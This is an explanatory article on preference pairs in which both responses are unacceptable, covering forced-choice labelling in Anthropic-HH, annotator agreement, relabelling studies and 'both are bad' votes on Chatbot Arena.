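# Forced choice between two bad responses in preference data

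## How preference comparisons are collected and used

A large language model first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions as people would like. Much of this later training relies on preference data, which are records of people's judgments about which of two responses is better. The best-known method that uses them is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that developers need people's judgments because nobody can write down a formula that scores how good a response is.

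Preference data consists of preference pairs. Someone writes a prompt, and either one language model writes two responses or two models write one each. A single model's responses differ because it picks its words partly at random. An annotator, a person whom developers pay or recruit to judge model responses, reads both and names the better one. The dataset records the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response.

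Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, reprint an ordinary pair from Anthropic-HH, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. A user asks for good side dishes to go with chicken. The chosen response lists baked potatoes, mashed potatoes, rice, salad and french fries. In the rejected response, the assistant only says that there are a few really great ones and offers to name them. Few people would dispute that label, since only the chosen response names any dishes.

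### From a label to a trained model

Developers can use such labels to train a reward model, which is usually a language model with its final step altered to return a single score for a prompt and a response. For each pair, the training procedure scores both responses and adjusts the reward model to raise the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. A formula called the Bradley-Terry model converts the difference between the two scores into an estimate of how likely a person is to pick one response over the other. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this to chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates how likely one is to beat the other. Once trained, the reward model can score responses that no annotator has seen. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them,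 and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty if the language model drifts too far from its original behavior.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can do without the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. For each pair, DPO computes how likely the model is to write each response, relative to a frozen copy of the model from before this training. It then raises the relative likelihood of the chosen response compared with that of the rejected one. DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model currently puts in the wrong order, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate. In their experiments, with models of up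 to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning, and it is much simpler to run. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) likens it to supervised learning, in which a model learns from a fixed set of labelled examples.

DPO and reward model training can use the same dataset. In both, the label is the model's only information about what the annotator thought, so the details of how labels are collected matter a good deal.

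### The Anthropic-HH dataset

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic gathered the data from crowdworkers, who were either US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk or freelancers on Upwork. Early on, roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data. The researchers looked at how these people wrote to the model, kept the ones whose conversations were sophisticated and varied, and ended up with around 30 "select" workers who received the high-priority tasks. They did not filter workers on label quality. They conjectured that people who write well and start interesting discussions also have better judgment about responses.

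Annotators in this project wrote their own prompts, chose between two responses to each, and carried on the conversation from there, so a typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. The responses came mostly from language models with 52 billion parameters.

Annotators did two tasks, which produced the two splits of the dataset. For the helpful split, they brought the model questions, writing jobs or plans to discuss, and picked the more helpful and honest response. For the harmless split, they tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour (red teaming) and picked the *more harmful* response, which counts as the worse one in training. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, summarises the step as labelling the response "more helpful or harmless", which obscures the reversal. Each conversation continued from the response the annotator picked, so conversations in the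 helpful split tended to improve and those in the harmless split tended to get worse. Bai and colleagues came to think that this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advised others to let conversations move in the better direction.

The splits also differ in which models wrote the responses. Almost all the harmlessness comparisons use responses from the earliest and least refined model, which had not yet learned from any human comparisons. Its responses were used in the first batch, which had 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. For the second batch, the researchers had the model write several responses at a time, most often 16, and used an early reward model to select among them. This batch had 52,000 helpfulness comparisons and only 2,000 harmlessness comparisons. The last batch used responses from models already in RLHF training,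 and all 22,000 of its comparisons were for helpfulness.

The researchers largely left it to the annotators to decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They told annotators that lying is not helpful but did not expect much fact-checking, and annotators often preferred responses with web links that did not work. In a longer page of guidance for the helpfulness task, the researchers suggested asking whether each response was "a thoughtful, honest, and reasonable attempt" to help. They also graded some sample responses. If a user wants the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta, an invented figure of $317 is a "terrible response" that annotators should never reward, and an admission that the assistant cannot look up fares is a good one. These grades judge single responses against a standard, but annotators had no button for entering such a judgment.

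Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, class Anthropic-HH as a first-generation general preference dataset and criticize it for weak models, simple prompts and limited quality control. Findings about Anthropic-HH may therefore not carry over to newer datasets. Researchers still use it, however. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes it as a standard benchmark and trains on about 70,000 of its pairs, and *Contrastive Activation-Guided Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation for Memory-Efficient LLM Alignment* (2026) takes its 500 evaluation prompts from the test portion.

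### Ties, skipped pairs and forced choice

The annotators chose from a row of buttons that ran from a strong preference for response A to a strong preference for response B. Lambert counts eight points on this scale, so it has no neutral middle. In *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject, he says such a scale "forces a direction". Bai and colleagues used the strength of a preference only to decide whether to keep a comparison. For each comparison they kept, the label recorded only which response was preferred, with no ties, and all labels had equal weight.

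Their annotators could partly avoid choosing between two bad responses. The longer guidance for the helpfulness task, which is in an appendix, told them to press one of the small buttons towards the middle if two responses were equally helpful or unhelpful, "especially if both have serious problems". The stated purpose was to avoid teaching the model bad behaviour. The researchers then left out every comparison at the weakest level of preference, so an annotator who followed the guidance exactly could keep a pair of bad responses out of the training data.

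This arrangement did not reliably remove pairs of bad responses. Annotators could also use the small buttons when both responses were excellent, so a discarded comparison did not show why the annotator had hesitated. An annotator who thought both responses were poor but one was clearly better had good reason to press a stronger button, which kept the pair in the dataset. Bai and colleagues mention the longer guidance only for the helpfulness task, so it is doubtful that red-teaming annotators received it. They do not describe any way to skip a pair, and annotators had to pick a response to continue the conversation. Late in the project, annotators from Upwork could rewrite one of the responses, and the dataset then recorded the rewrite as better than the original. This affected less than 10% of the last batch. Yeh and colleagues later had new annotators label a sample of Anthropic-HH and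 found that it still contained pairs of bad responses.

A forced choice is an answer format in which the annotator must name one response as better. The buttons of Anthropic-HH forced a choice in this sense, although discarding weak preferences softened the effect. Comparisons don't require this format. In the paper that scaled up learning from human comparisons to deep neural networks, Christiano and colleagues let people answer that two options were equally good or that they could not compare them. They stored the first answer as an even split between the two options and dropped the second from the data. Language model developers mostly did not adopt these options. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) notes that earlier preference datasets contain no ties and models them as if annotators who saw a tie had picked a winner at random. Wang and colleagues offered their annotators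 six grades of preference, also without a tie, and a seventh answer for when neither response is valid.

### Why developers ask for comparisons

Annotators could instead score each response separately, say from 1 to 5, but the usual objection is that people are bad at this. Christiano and colleagues say they used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores. This is plausible, because one annotator's 3 may be another's 4, while both can see at once that a list of side dishes is better than an offer to produce one.

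That paper is influential, but it offers limited evidence that people compare more consistently than they score. Christiano and colleagues report this as their experience, without a figure, and the people involved were judging one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. The paper did measure how well a system learns from comparisons and from scores when a computer program supplies both without error. Comparisons worked much better for the simulated robots, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much there, but neither method had a consistent lead on the Atari games. Because no people supplied these judgments, the result doesn't show how reliable human scores are. Other researchers have since tested whether people are more consistent when comparing written responses than when scoring them.

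A second argument is about effort. Rafailov and colleagues note that relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, and Lambert describes as a core intuition of the field that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. This seems right, and it explains why developers collect so many judgments. But the argument compares judging with writing, so it supports scoring answers individually as much as comparing them. It also rests on the assumption that one of the two answers is good.

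According to Lambert, almost everyone trains on comparisons reduced to a chosen and a rejected response, and keeps any ratings separately.

### How far annotators agree

Most prompts have no answer key, so researchers judge label quality largely by inter-annotator agreement, which is how often different annotators give the same label to the same pair. A raw percentage can mislead because two people who choose A or B at random will agree about half the time. Researchers therefore often report a kappa, which is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and a kappa of 1 means full agreement.

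Anthropic-HH does poorly by this standard. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers agreed on about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons. They call this agreement poor, although they suspected that the sample was worse than the rest of the data. If each group picked A about half the time, they would agree on about 50% of comparisons by chance, and 63% agreement would correspond to a kappa of 0.26.

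Kappas from different studies are hard to compare. Yeh and colleagues use Fleiss's kappa, a version for three or more annotators, and read values above 0.2 as fair and above 0.4 as moderate. Wang and colleagues report 0.89 for their own dataset, using a weighted version that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Before calculating it, they kept only the three annotations closest to one another for each pair and discarded pairs where even these three differed widely. They acknowledge that some of the agreement results from this filtering.

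Agreement between annotators under a forced choice also shows only that they ranked the responses in the same order. Two annotators may both choose response A and both consider it useless. If both responses in the chicken pair had merely offered to talk about some dishes without listing any, the annotator would have had the same buttons, and a strong enough preference would have added a record in the same form as the real one. Lambert says explicitly that the chosen response is often not a correct answer, only a better one than the alternative shown, and he holds that models can still learn from well-labelled pairs in which both responses are wrong. That may be true, but nobody who trains a model on the finished dataset can tell such a pair from the real chicken pair, because the annotator had no way to say whether either response was acceptable.

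## Pairs in which both responses fail

A both-bad pair is a preference pair in which neither response is an acceptable answer to the prompt. A response can be acceptable without being excellent. For example, a plain list is acceptable to someone who wants side dishes, but a response that only offers to name some is not.

Suppose an annotator would rate the two responses *a* and *b* on some scale of quality, and would call any response rated below an acceptance threshold *t* bad. The pair is both-bad for that annotator if even the better response falls below the threshold, so that max(*a*, *b*) < *t*. This condition does not measure how far apart *a* and *b* are.

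Both responses can stay on the subject but ignore the instruction. In a pair that Yeh and colleagues reprint, a user asks which breed of dog is the smallest. In one response the assistant says it isn't up to date on dogs, and in the other it asks whether the user has a specific type in mind. Both responses can also be off topic, or both can contain false or invented statements. Yeh and colleagues put all three failures into one category, which makes sense because they often occur together. In another of their pairs, a user who wants milk chocolate with caramel has to repeat the word "milk". In the chosen response the assistant asks yet again what type the user would like, and adds a lecture on chocolate that gives two incompatible accounts of what milk chocolate is made from. In the rejected response it asks what the user means by "like I said".

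False statements are the hardest of these failures to judge. Yeh and colleagues give the example of two responses about what is wrong with Netflix. One includes the claim that Netflix tends to stop streaming shows that people are following, and the other includes the claim that new titles take several months to arrive. They count both claims as misinformation. But streaming services do lose shows, and some films reach them late, so an annotator could reasonably call these claims exaggerated and accept either response.

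### The joke about Six and Seven

In a clearer case, a user asks, "Why was Six afraid of Seven?" The assistant doesn't recognize the joke and asks who the user is talking about. The user gives the punch line, "Because Seven Eight Nine." The assistant offers other punch lines, including one about the Niagara River, and the user says they aren't funny. The assistant then asks what is funny about the original, and the user explains that "eight" and "ate" sound the same.

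The assistant could easily have given an acceptable reply here, by saying that it now sees the pun or by telling another joke of the same kind. In the chosen response, it says that it is probably more fun to make up an explanation oneself. It then suggests that "eight" refers to the Eight Immortals, who could perhaps turn into an eight-legged monster such as a spider, or into one another, and so become "seven" and "nine". The Eight Immortals are figures in Chinese and Taoist legend, but they have nothing to do with the joke. In the rejected response, the assistant asks for the homophone of "seven" and "ate", which sound nothing alike, even though the user has just explained which words do.

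Yeh and colleagues conclude that in both responses the assistant failed to understand the joke. One can make only a weak case for each. The story is at least an attempt to play along, while the question is short and wastes less of the user's time. The original annotator preferred the story.

### Level and difference

It is easy to confuse whether the better response in a pair is acceptable with how much better it is than the other response. The better response can be acceptable or unacceptable, and the gap can be large or small, so there are four kinds of pair.

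| | Large difference | Small difference |
|---|---|---|
| **Better response is acceptable** | Ordinary pair: a list of side dishes against an offer to name some | Tie between good responses: two sensible lists of side dishes |
| **Better response is not acceptable** | Unequally bad pair: two wrong answers, one much nearer the truth | Equally bad pair: the two replies to the joke |

Forced choice works as intended when one response is better than the other. When both are equally good, the label is arbitrary, but training still favors a response that a user would be happy with. Equally bad pairs are the worst case because the label is just as arbitrary and training favors a response that nobody should want. If annotators chose at random between such responses, the labels would largely cancel out and the main harm would be wasted data. The greater danger is that annotators share a preference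 for something unimportant, such as length, and the model learns it.

When one bad response is worse than the other, the label can carry information about what makes a response better. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, isolated the effect of this difference in a toy experiment that used the number of bold section headings in a response as a stand-in for its quality. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially wrote 5.9 headings per response. The researchers used DPO to train it on pairs in which the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two, so both were "worse" than what the model already wrote. Afterwards it wrote 81.1 headings per response. When both responses in each pair had three headings, the number barely changed, to 6.1. When the chosen response had two headings and the rejected one had three, it fell to 1.1.

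So the model learned from the difference between the responses even though both were below its own level, and it learned almost nothing when there was no difference. Eighty-one headings is hardly an improvement in the ordinary sense, though. Geng and colleagues also got good results in realistic experiments, but there "weak" meant that a response came from a model no better than the one being trained. In their main setup, GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, rated the chosen responses 3.98 out of 5 on average, so many of them were presumably acceptable.

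In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) studied a case closer to the both-bad pair. They had language models answer questions with known answers ten times each, discarded the correct answers, and paired the wrong ones. In most of their setups, a language model judged which answer in each pair was less wrong. After DPO training on 4,000 such pairs, Llama3-8B found the shortest route through a network in up to 30% of its attempts, compared with 14% before. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, the gain was at most 3 percentage points. The test sets had only about 60 questions or fewer, so the exact figures are not very reliable. Still, the results are good evidence that comparisons between two wrong answers can be useful for training, provided that one answer really is better.

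### Some hard cases

Suppose a user asks for a French translation of a letter. One response is in French but gets the date of a meeting wrong, and the other is an accurate summary in English. The user can send neither, so the pair is both-bad. But it is hard to place in the grid, because a factual error and an ignored instruction have no common scale. An annotator who cares most about accuracy will pick the summary, one who cares most about following instructions will pick the translation, and each may feel sure that the difference is large.

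Yeh and colleagues give a similar example, in which the user asks whether a dog whistle would get a reaction from the neighborhood dogs. The chosen response explains "dog whistle" as a political term, which is off topic, while the rejected one describes the actual whistle. Yeh and colleagues regard the request as harmful and say that neither response is suitable, so an annotator must weigh irrelevance against harm. This seems too severe, since annoying some dogs is a minor harm and the rejected response at least describes the right object. If the harm is disregarded, only the chosen response fails, and this is an ordinary pair with the wrong label.

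Two wrong answers both fail by definition, even if one is closer to the truth. Yao and colleagues give the example of a shortest path whose true length is 5. A path of length 8 is less wrong than one of length 11, and a traveler would prefer it. Closeness doesn't always help, since a phone number with one wrong digit is as useless as one with five. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their measures of wrongness are imperfect, and judging was difficult even by those measures. Their methods of picking the less wrong answer were right 55% of the time on average, barely better than guessing. The best method, which had GPT-4o score each answer and kept only the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps in score, reached 71%. The judges struggled most when the two answers were about equally wrong. Human annotators might do better, but the experiment didn't include any.

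Whether a refusal counts as a failure depends on what the assistant could have done. If it has no access to flight prices, saying so is the right answer, as in the guidance that Bai and colleagues wrote for their annotators. A pair containing that answer and an invented fare is ordinary, because one response is good. But if the user asks for the smallest breed of dog, the assistant ought to know. A response that says it doesn't know fails, and so does one that confidently names the Great Dane. The first is still clearly better, since it doesn't mislead anyone.

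The most awkward case is a response that is bad only by a strict standard. In one of Yeh and colleagues' pairs, a user has just moved to a new city and asks how to meet people. In the chosen response, the assistant says it is no expert and offers to connect the user with a service that can help. In the rejected response, it wishes the user well and describes a study by Mark Granovetter of how friendships formed among Stanford students. It then describes the book *Getting a Job*, which it attributes to Michael Norton, on how people find work through friends. According to Yeh and colleagues, a demanding annotator would call both responses bad, while a lenient one would find the chosen response slightly better.

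The strict view looks right here, since neither response contains a usable suggestion. Yeh and colleagues don't mention a second reason. *Getting a Job* is Granovetter's own book, so the rejected response contains a false statement that few annotators would catch. Whether a pair looks both-bad thus depends on how much the annotator checks as well as on the annotator's threshold.

### Disagreement over thresholds

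Yeh and colleagues treat the new-city pair as a case of different thresholds, in which annotators see the same strengths and weaknesses but disagree about how serious they are. Their purest example is about when Black Friday sales start. One response is that it depends on the business, and the other is that sales generally don't start until November. Some annotators labelled the pair "both are good" and others "both are bad", but they didn't disagree about which response was better. In the notation above, they could agree on *a* and *b* and differ only on *t*.

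A pair can therefore be both-bad for one annotator and not for another. To handle this, Yeh and colleagues had three annotators label each pair and took the majority's answer. This is sensible, but a stricter group would label more of the same pairs both-bad. Written guidelines can reduce these differences by setting a common threshold. Offering a "both are bad" answer can also lower measured agreement, because two people who rank the responses in the same order count as disagreeing if one chooses that answer and the other names a winner.

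### Disagreement over taste

Most disagreement between annotators is unrelated to pairs in which both responses are bad. In one of Yeh and colleagues' examples, a user wants more ideas for things to do in San Diego. One response suggests Legoland and the zoo, and the other suggests shops and craft beer. Both are acceptable, and the choice depends on the user's interests.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied such disagreements in two datasets with several annotators per pair. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair and could call it a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers worked out preferences from the scores. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where everyone had at most a slight preference. The researchers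 read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
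| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both responses refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Invented facts, garbled output and other mistakes | 14% | 24% |

Low agreement between annotators is weak evidence that both responses in a pair are bad, because most disagreements are about style. When annotators disagree over which of two refried bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" is better, both may be perfectly good, and an option to reject both would not help.

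None of the ten causes of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues list is that both responses fail, which is unsurprising in a study of disagreement. But both-bad pairs could well fall under errors, because the researchers note that annotators can miss a mistake or differ over how much it matters. Pairs of refusals could also include some, since both responses ignore the instruction if the request was harmless. If the assistant was right to refuse, both responses may be fine, with annotators disagreeing about tone. When only one response refuses, annotators often disagree about which response is acceptable. For example, one prompt asks for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government, and an annotator who thinks the refusal absurd will probably be content with the response that complies.

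### Pairs in which both responses are harmful

A response can also be unacceptable because it does exactly what the user asked. In one of Yeh and colleagues' examples, a user planning to rob a neighbor asks whether to go late at night. Both responses discuss the timing, and neither discourages the robbery. Unlike the responses in the joke pair, which failed to engage with the user's point, these should have refused the request.

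Yeh and colleagues therefore put harmful pairs in a separate category, arguing that annotators have no justifiable basis for calling one such response less harmful than the other. But in their own example about pipe bombs, one response is a vague and useless remark about natural products, while the other lists components and tools. The second is plainly more dangerous, so harmful pairs can be unequally bad too. Their annotators, however, had a single "both are bad" answer for every kind of failure, so a count of that answer includes the robbery pair along with the joke.

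## How often both responses are bad

Counting the both-bad pairs in a finished preference dataset requires showing the pairs to new judges and giving them more answer options than the original two-way choice. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe doing this for Anthropic-HH in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, in work the group first published in October 2024.

### Relabelling Anthropic-HH

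The group first had eight reward models score both responses in every pair, and counted a model as agreeing with the original label if it gave the chosen response the higher score. They then divided the dataset into four parts by how many of the eight agreed. The two parts with low or no agreement made up 7% and 19% of the dataset, and the other two made up 37% each.

This vote shows which labels look doubtful, but it can't identify pairs in which both responses are bad. All eight reward models may agree with a label when both responses are poor but one is slightly better, and they may split over two excellent responses. The researchers therefore had people read 160 pairs, 40 from each group. Half of the pairs came from the helpful split and half from the harmless split.

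Three annotators from the researchers' own laboratory labelled every pair. All had experience with RLHF and already knew the dataset. They could answer that the chosen response was better, the rejected response was better, both were good or both were bad. As in Anthropic's original project, they decided for themselves what counted as helpful or harmless, and they wrote down their reasons. The researchers took the majority's answer and marked a pair "uncertain" if all three differed, which happened in less than 5% of cases.

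The panel judged both responses bad in about 25% of the pairs, or 40 of the 160. In another 25% or so, the majority preferred the rejected response, contradicting the original label. At most half the pairs received one of the two answers that don't dispute the original record. Fleiss's kappa was 0.46, which is moderate agreement. The three panelists were colleagues who work on the same subject, so they probably share more of their standards than three strangers would. A different panel might well have agreed less and drawn the line for "bad" elsewhere.

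### Six causes of unreliable labels

The researchers next went through the pairs labelled "both are bad" or "rejected is better", and the pairs the annotators disagreed on. They gave each pair a code for what had gone wrong and grouped the codes into six causes. The table shows how often each cause occurred in two of these sets.

| Cause | Pairs with low agreement | "Both are bad" pairs |
|---|---|---|
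| Clear mistake in the original label | 2% | 0% |
| Subjective question, little context | 28% | 0% |
| Different preference criteria | 29% | 25% |
| Different thresholds | 37% | 0% |
| Harmful suggestions in both responses | 0% | 39% |
| Misinformation or irrelevance in both responses | 4% | 36% |

The two columns have little in common, partly because of the method. A pair could enter the right-hand column only if at least two of the three annotators rejected both responses, so most pairs the annotators disagreed on ended up in the left-hand column.

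The 25% for different criteria includes pairs that also belong in a count of both-bad pairs. One of the codes under this heading covers pairs in which the responses have different kinds of flaw, such as one that is incomplete and another that contains misinformation. This may explain how annotators could agree that both responses were bad but still differ in their criteria. The letter to be translated into French is an example of such a pair.

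These percentages represent small numbers of pairs. Of the 40 pairs, about 16 had two harmful responses, 10 had responses with different flaws or strengths, and 14 had two responses that were false or irrelevant. The assistant simply failed to answer in those 14 pairs, which make up 9% of the sample. For a random sample of 160, a rough 95% confidence interval for that figure would be 5% to 14%.

### From the sample to the whole dataset

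The researchers took 40 of the 160 pairs from each group, so a pair in the smallest group was about five times as likely to be selected as a pair in one of the largest. This is a good way to study doubtful labels because it yields plenty of them, but it distorts any overall figure, so neither 25% nor 9% is an estimate for the whole Anthropic-HH dataset.

To correct for this, one would weight the share of both-bad pairs in each group by the group's size. Even without those shares, the group sizes limit the possible range. The 40 both-bad pairs would represent 7% of the dataset if they all came from the smallest group, and 37% if they all came from one of the largest. The same reasoning gives a range of 2% to 13% for the narrower category of false or irrelevant responses. These limits ignore sampling error, so the real uncertainty is wider.

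Neither extreme is likely. Reward models probably disagree with the original label more often when both responses are bad, because the label is then closer to arbitrary. Suppose both responses were bad in 40% of pairs in the group with the least agreement, and in 30%, 20% and 10% of pairs in the other groups as agreement increased. The overall share would still be 25% in the sample, but about 20% in the dataset.

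The sample also contains too many pairs from the harmless split, which supplied half of the sample but makes up only about 27% of Anthropic-HH by Bai and colleagues' counts. If all 16 pairs of harmful responses came from that split, they would represent about 5% of the dataset instead of 10%. If all 14 pairs of false or irrelevant responses came from the helpful split, their share would rise from 9% to about 13%. These adjustments nearly cancel out. A fair guess is that judges as strict as these would reject both responses in around a fifth of the dataset, but a tenth or a third would not be very surprising.

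### A count by GPT-4

In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to clean the same dataset, which they call HH-RLHF. They told GPT-4 to ignore the original labels and pick the better response in each pair, and they repeated the question four times. It could decline to choose only if it judged both responses toxic or harmful. They sorted the pairs into six types.

| Type | Definition | Training pairs | Harmlessness test pairs |
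|---|---|---|---|
| Same | GPT-4 picked the chosen response at least three times | 51,714 (67.8%) | 799 (34.6%) |
| Opposite | GPT-4 picked the rejected response at least three times | 20,938 (27.5%) | 485 (21.0%) |
| Vague | GPT-4 picked each response twice | 2,368 (3.1%) | 116 (5.0%) |
| Toxic | See below | 634 (0.8%) | 903 (39.1%) |
| Repetitive | The two responses are identical | 548 (0.7%) | 0 |
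| Empty | One response is blank | 54 (0.1%) | 4 (0.2%) |

Liu and colleagues define the "toxic" type in two ways. In the text of the paper, it covers any pair whose chosen response is toxic, but in their instructions to GPT-4, it covers pairs in which both responses are toxic or harmful. The counts are based on those instructions, so it is safer to assume the second definition, which corresponds to the harmful pairs of Yeh and colleagues.

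The share of toxic pairs is 0.8% in the training data and 39% in the harmlessness test set, probably because the training data contain few or no harmlessness pairs. Liu and colleagues describe another test set as a mixture of all four kinds of test data, yet it has only 39 toxic pairs, while the harmlessness test set alone has 903. For every type of pair, the count in this supposed mixture is within about ten of the combined count from two of the helpfulness test sets. The training data have almost the same share of toxic pairs as this set, so they presumably come from the helpfulness comparisons too.

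The 39% is therefore the better figure for the harmless split. A high figure is expected there because the annotators were trying to provoke harmful behaviour. If 39% holds for the whole split, pairs of harmful responses make up about a tenth of Anthropic-HH. That is double the 5% suggested by the human annotators, but their sample had only 16 such pairs, so the difference is not very reliable.

None of the six types covers two responses that are harmless but useless. GPT-4 had to pick a winner in such cases, as the original annotators did, so the joke pair could only have been "same", "opposite" or "vague". The "vague" label doesn't identify these pairs, because it means only that GPT-4 had no stable preference, which can also happen with two good responses. The researchers treated the "same" and "opposite" pairs, which make up 95% of the training data, as reliable and kept them. Their cleaned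 dataset may well be better than the original, but it could still contain pairs in which both responses are bad.

More answer options might not have fixed this, because language models seem reluctant to call a tie. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 judged pairs of responses that people had already compared. It called a tie in only 4.25% of single-question conversations, even though two poor responses also counted as a tie. In 1,102 cases it preferred the response that the human had rejected. People comparing responses on the same kind of site call a tie in roughly a third of cases. A language model's count of both-bad pairs is therefore likely to be too low unless someone has checked it against human answers.

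### Votes on Chatbot Arena

The largest record of votes in which people could reject both responses comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models. A visitor types a prompt, reads responses from two unnamed models and votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.8 million of these votes, from May 2023 to August 2024. Visitors chose "both are bad" in 17.0% of them and a tie in another 18.7%.

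These visitors are unpaid people with an interest in AI rather than annotators in the usual sense, and the site uses their votes to rank models. They wrote the prompts themselves, so they knew what they wanted, which gives them an advantage over annotators who have to guess what a stranger meant. Chen and colleagues also model a "both are bad" vote with the same threshold condition that defines a both-bad pair.

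How often visitors reject both responses depends on which models are competing. The rate was 23.2% in contests between two open-weight models and 13.0% in those between dated versions of OpenAI and Anthropic models. The difficulty of the prompt seems to matter less. Among conversations with a single prompt, the rate was 17.2% overall and 14.7% for easy prompts in English, meaning those that involved no code, mathematics, complexity or problem-solving. Refusals explain little of the total, which was still 16.6% without the contests that included a refusal.

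The figures may understate the problem for training data, because each contest on the site is between two different models. Preference pairs often contain two responses from the same model, and these tend to fail together. If a model fails on 30% of prompts, both responses would fail on 9% of prompts if failures were independent, and on 30% if failure depended entirely on the prompt. The rate for real models is somewhere in between, and a model that lacks a piece of knowledge will usually lack it on the second attempt too.

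### Coding arenas

LMArena's *WebDev Arena* reports on a related site where visitors vote on small web applications written by language models. Both-bad votes made up 18% of the total there, against 16% on Chatbot Arena over the period it compares. Ordinary ties differed more, at 7.8% of votes on the coding site and 16% on Chatbot Arena. Of the votes that picked no winner, about 70% on the coding site were therefore both-bad votes, compared with half on Chatbot Arena.

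LMArena traced the rejections to code that would not compile and code that used nonexistent or unimported libraries. Llama 3.1 was the main source of these errors. They are much more clear-cut failures than most of those in Anthropic-HH, because anyone would judge an application that doesn't load to be bad.

Newer collections of coding votes tend to discard information about when both responses are bad. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) released 6,858 comparisons of websites from Code Arena, where users prompt two hidden models and vote for the website they prefer. It removed all ties and kept only websites that had built successfully, which excludes the failures that LMArena had described. BigCodeArena offers a "both bad" button, but *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) uses only votes for a winner in its analysis of the site's 4,731 conversations. These choices suit the papers' purposes,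 which were to predict which website people prefer and to calculate how many votes it takes to separate two models. But anyone who trains on the filtered comparisons will see a winner in every one, just as in a dataset built on forced choice.

### What draws on these sites mean

Rankings built from arena votes generally treat a tie and a "both are bad" vote alike. When Chen and colleagues rate models, they count either vote as half a win for each side.

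In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that a draw mostly reflects the prompt rather than the models, because two models of very different ability can both answer an easy question. They tested this by using models' ratings to predict the next result in three sets of arena votes, where 30–40% of the contests were draws. The predictions improved slightly, by up to 3% on average for a given rating method, when draws no longer changed the ratings. Leaving out the same number of contests at random made no real difference.

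GPT-4.1 rated 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity from 0 to 5. Draws were 37% more likely than usual on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the least subjective ones. The gap between the two models' own ratings had little effect on how often they drew.

This is decent evidence that many draws are between two good answers to an easy question. It doesn't show that most are, because Tang and colleagues counted ties and "both are bad" votes together. They also found that draws were about as common on hard prompts as on average ones. Ties between good answers may become rarer as prompts get harder while rejections become more common, leaving the total about the same. Chen and colleagues found a lower rate of rejection on easy prompts, which fits this explanation, but testing it would require counting the two kinds of draw separately.

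### Whether better models have made both-bad pairs rarer

Visitors to Chatbot Arena rejected both responses in 19.4% of contests in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, although the models improved a great deal between those months. Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model from August 2024 would score about 78% against a typical model from May 2023, with a draw counted as half a point.

The researchers think the visitors became stricter. To test this, they selected 1.26 million contests between models that had not changed, such as dated versions that a company had promised to leave alone. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose for all fourteen pairs that were compared often in both 2023 and 2024, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%. It also rose by 1.90 points a month among returning visitors, and people who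 arrived later were also stricter from their first vote.

Harder prompts could also explain the rise. People may have asked more of the models as they learned what was possible, so the same two models would fail more often even if people's standards stayed the same. The available data give this explanation limited support. Adjusting for the language, subject, difficulty and length of the prompts reduced the monthly rise only from 1.71 to 1.57 points, and the rise was still 1.30 points on easy English prompts.

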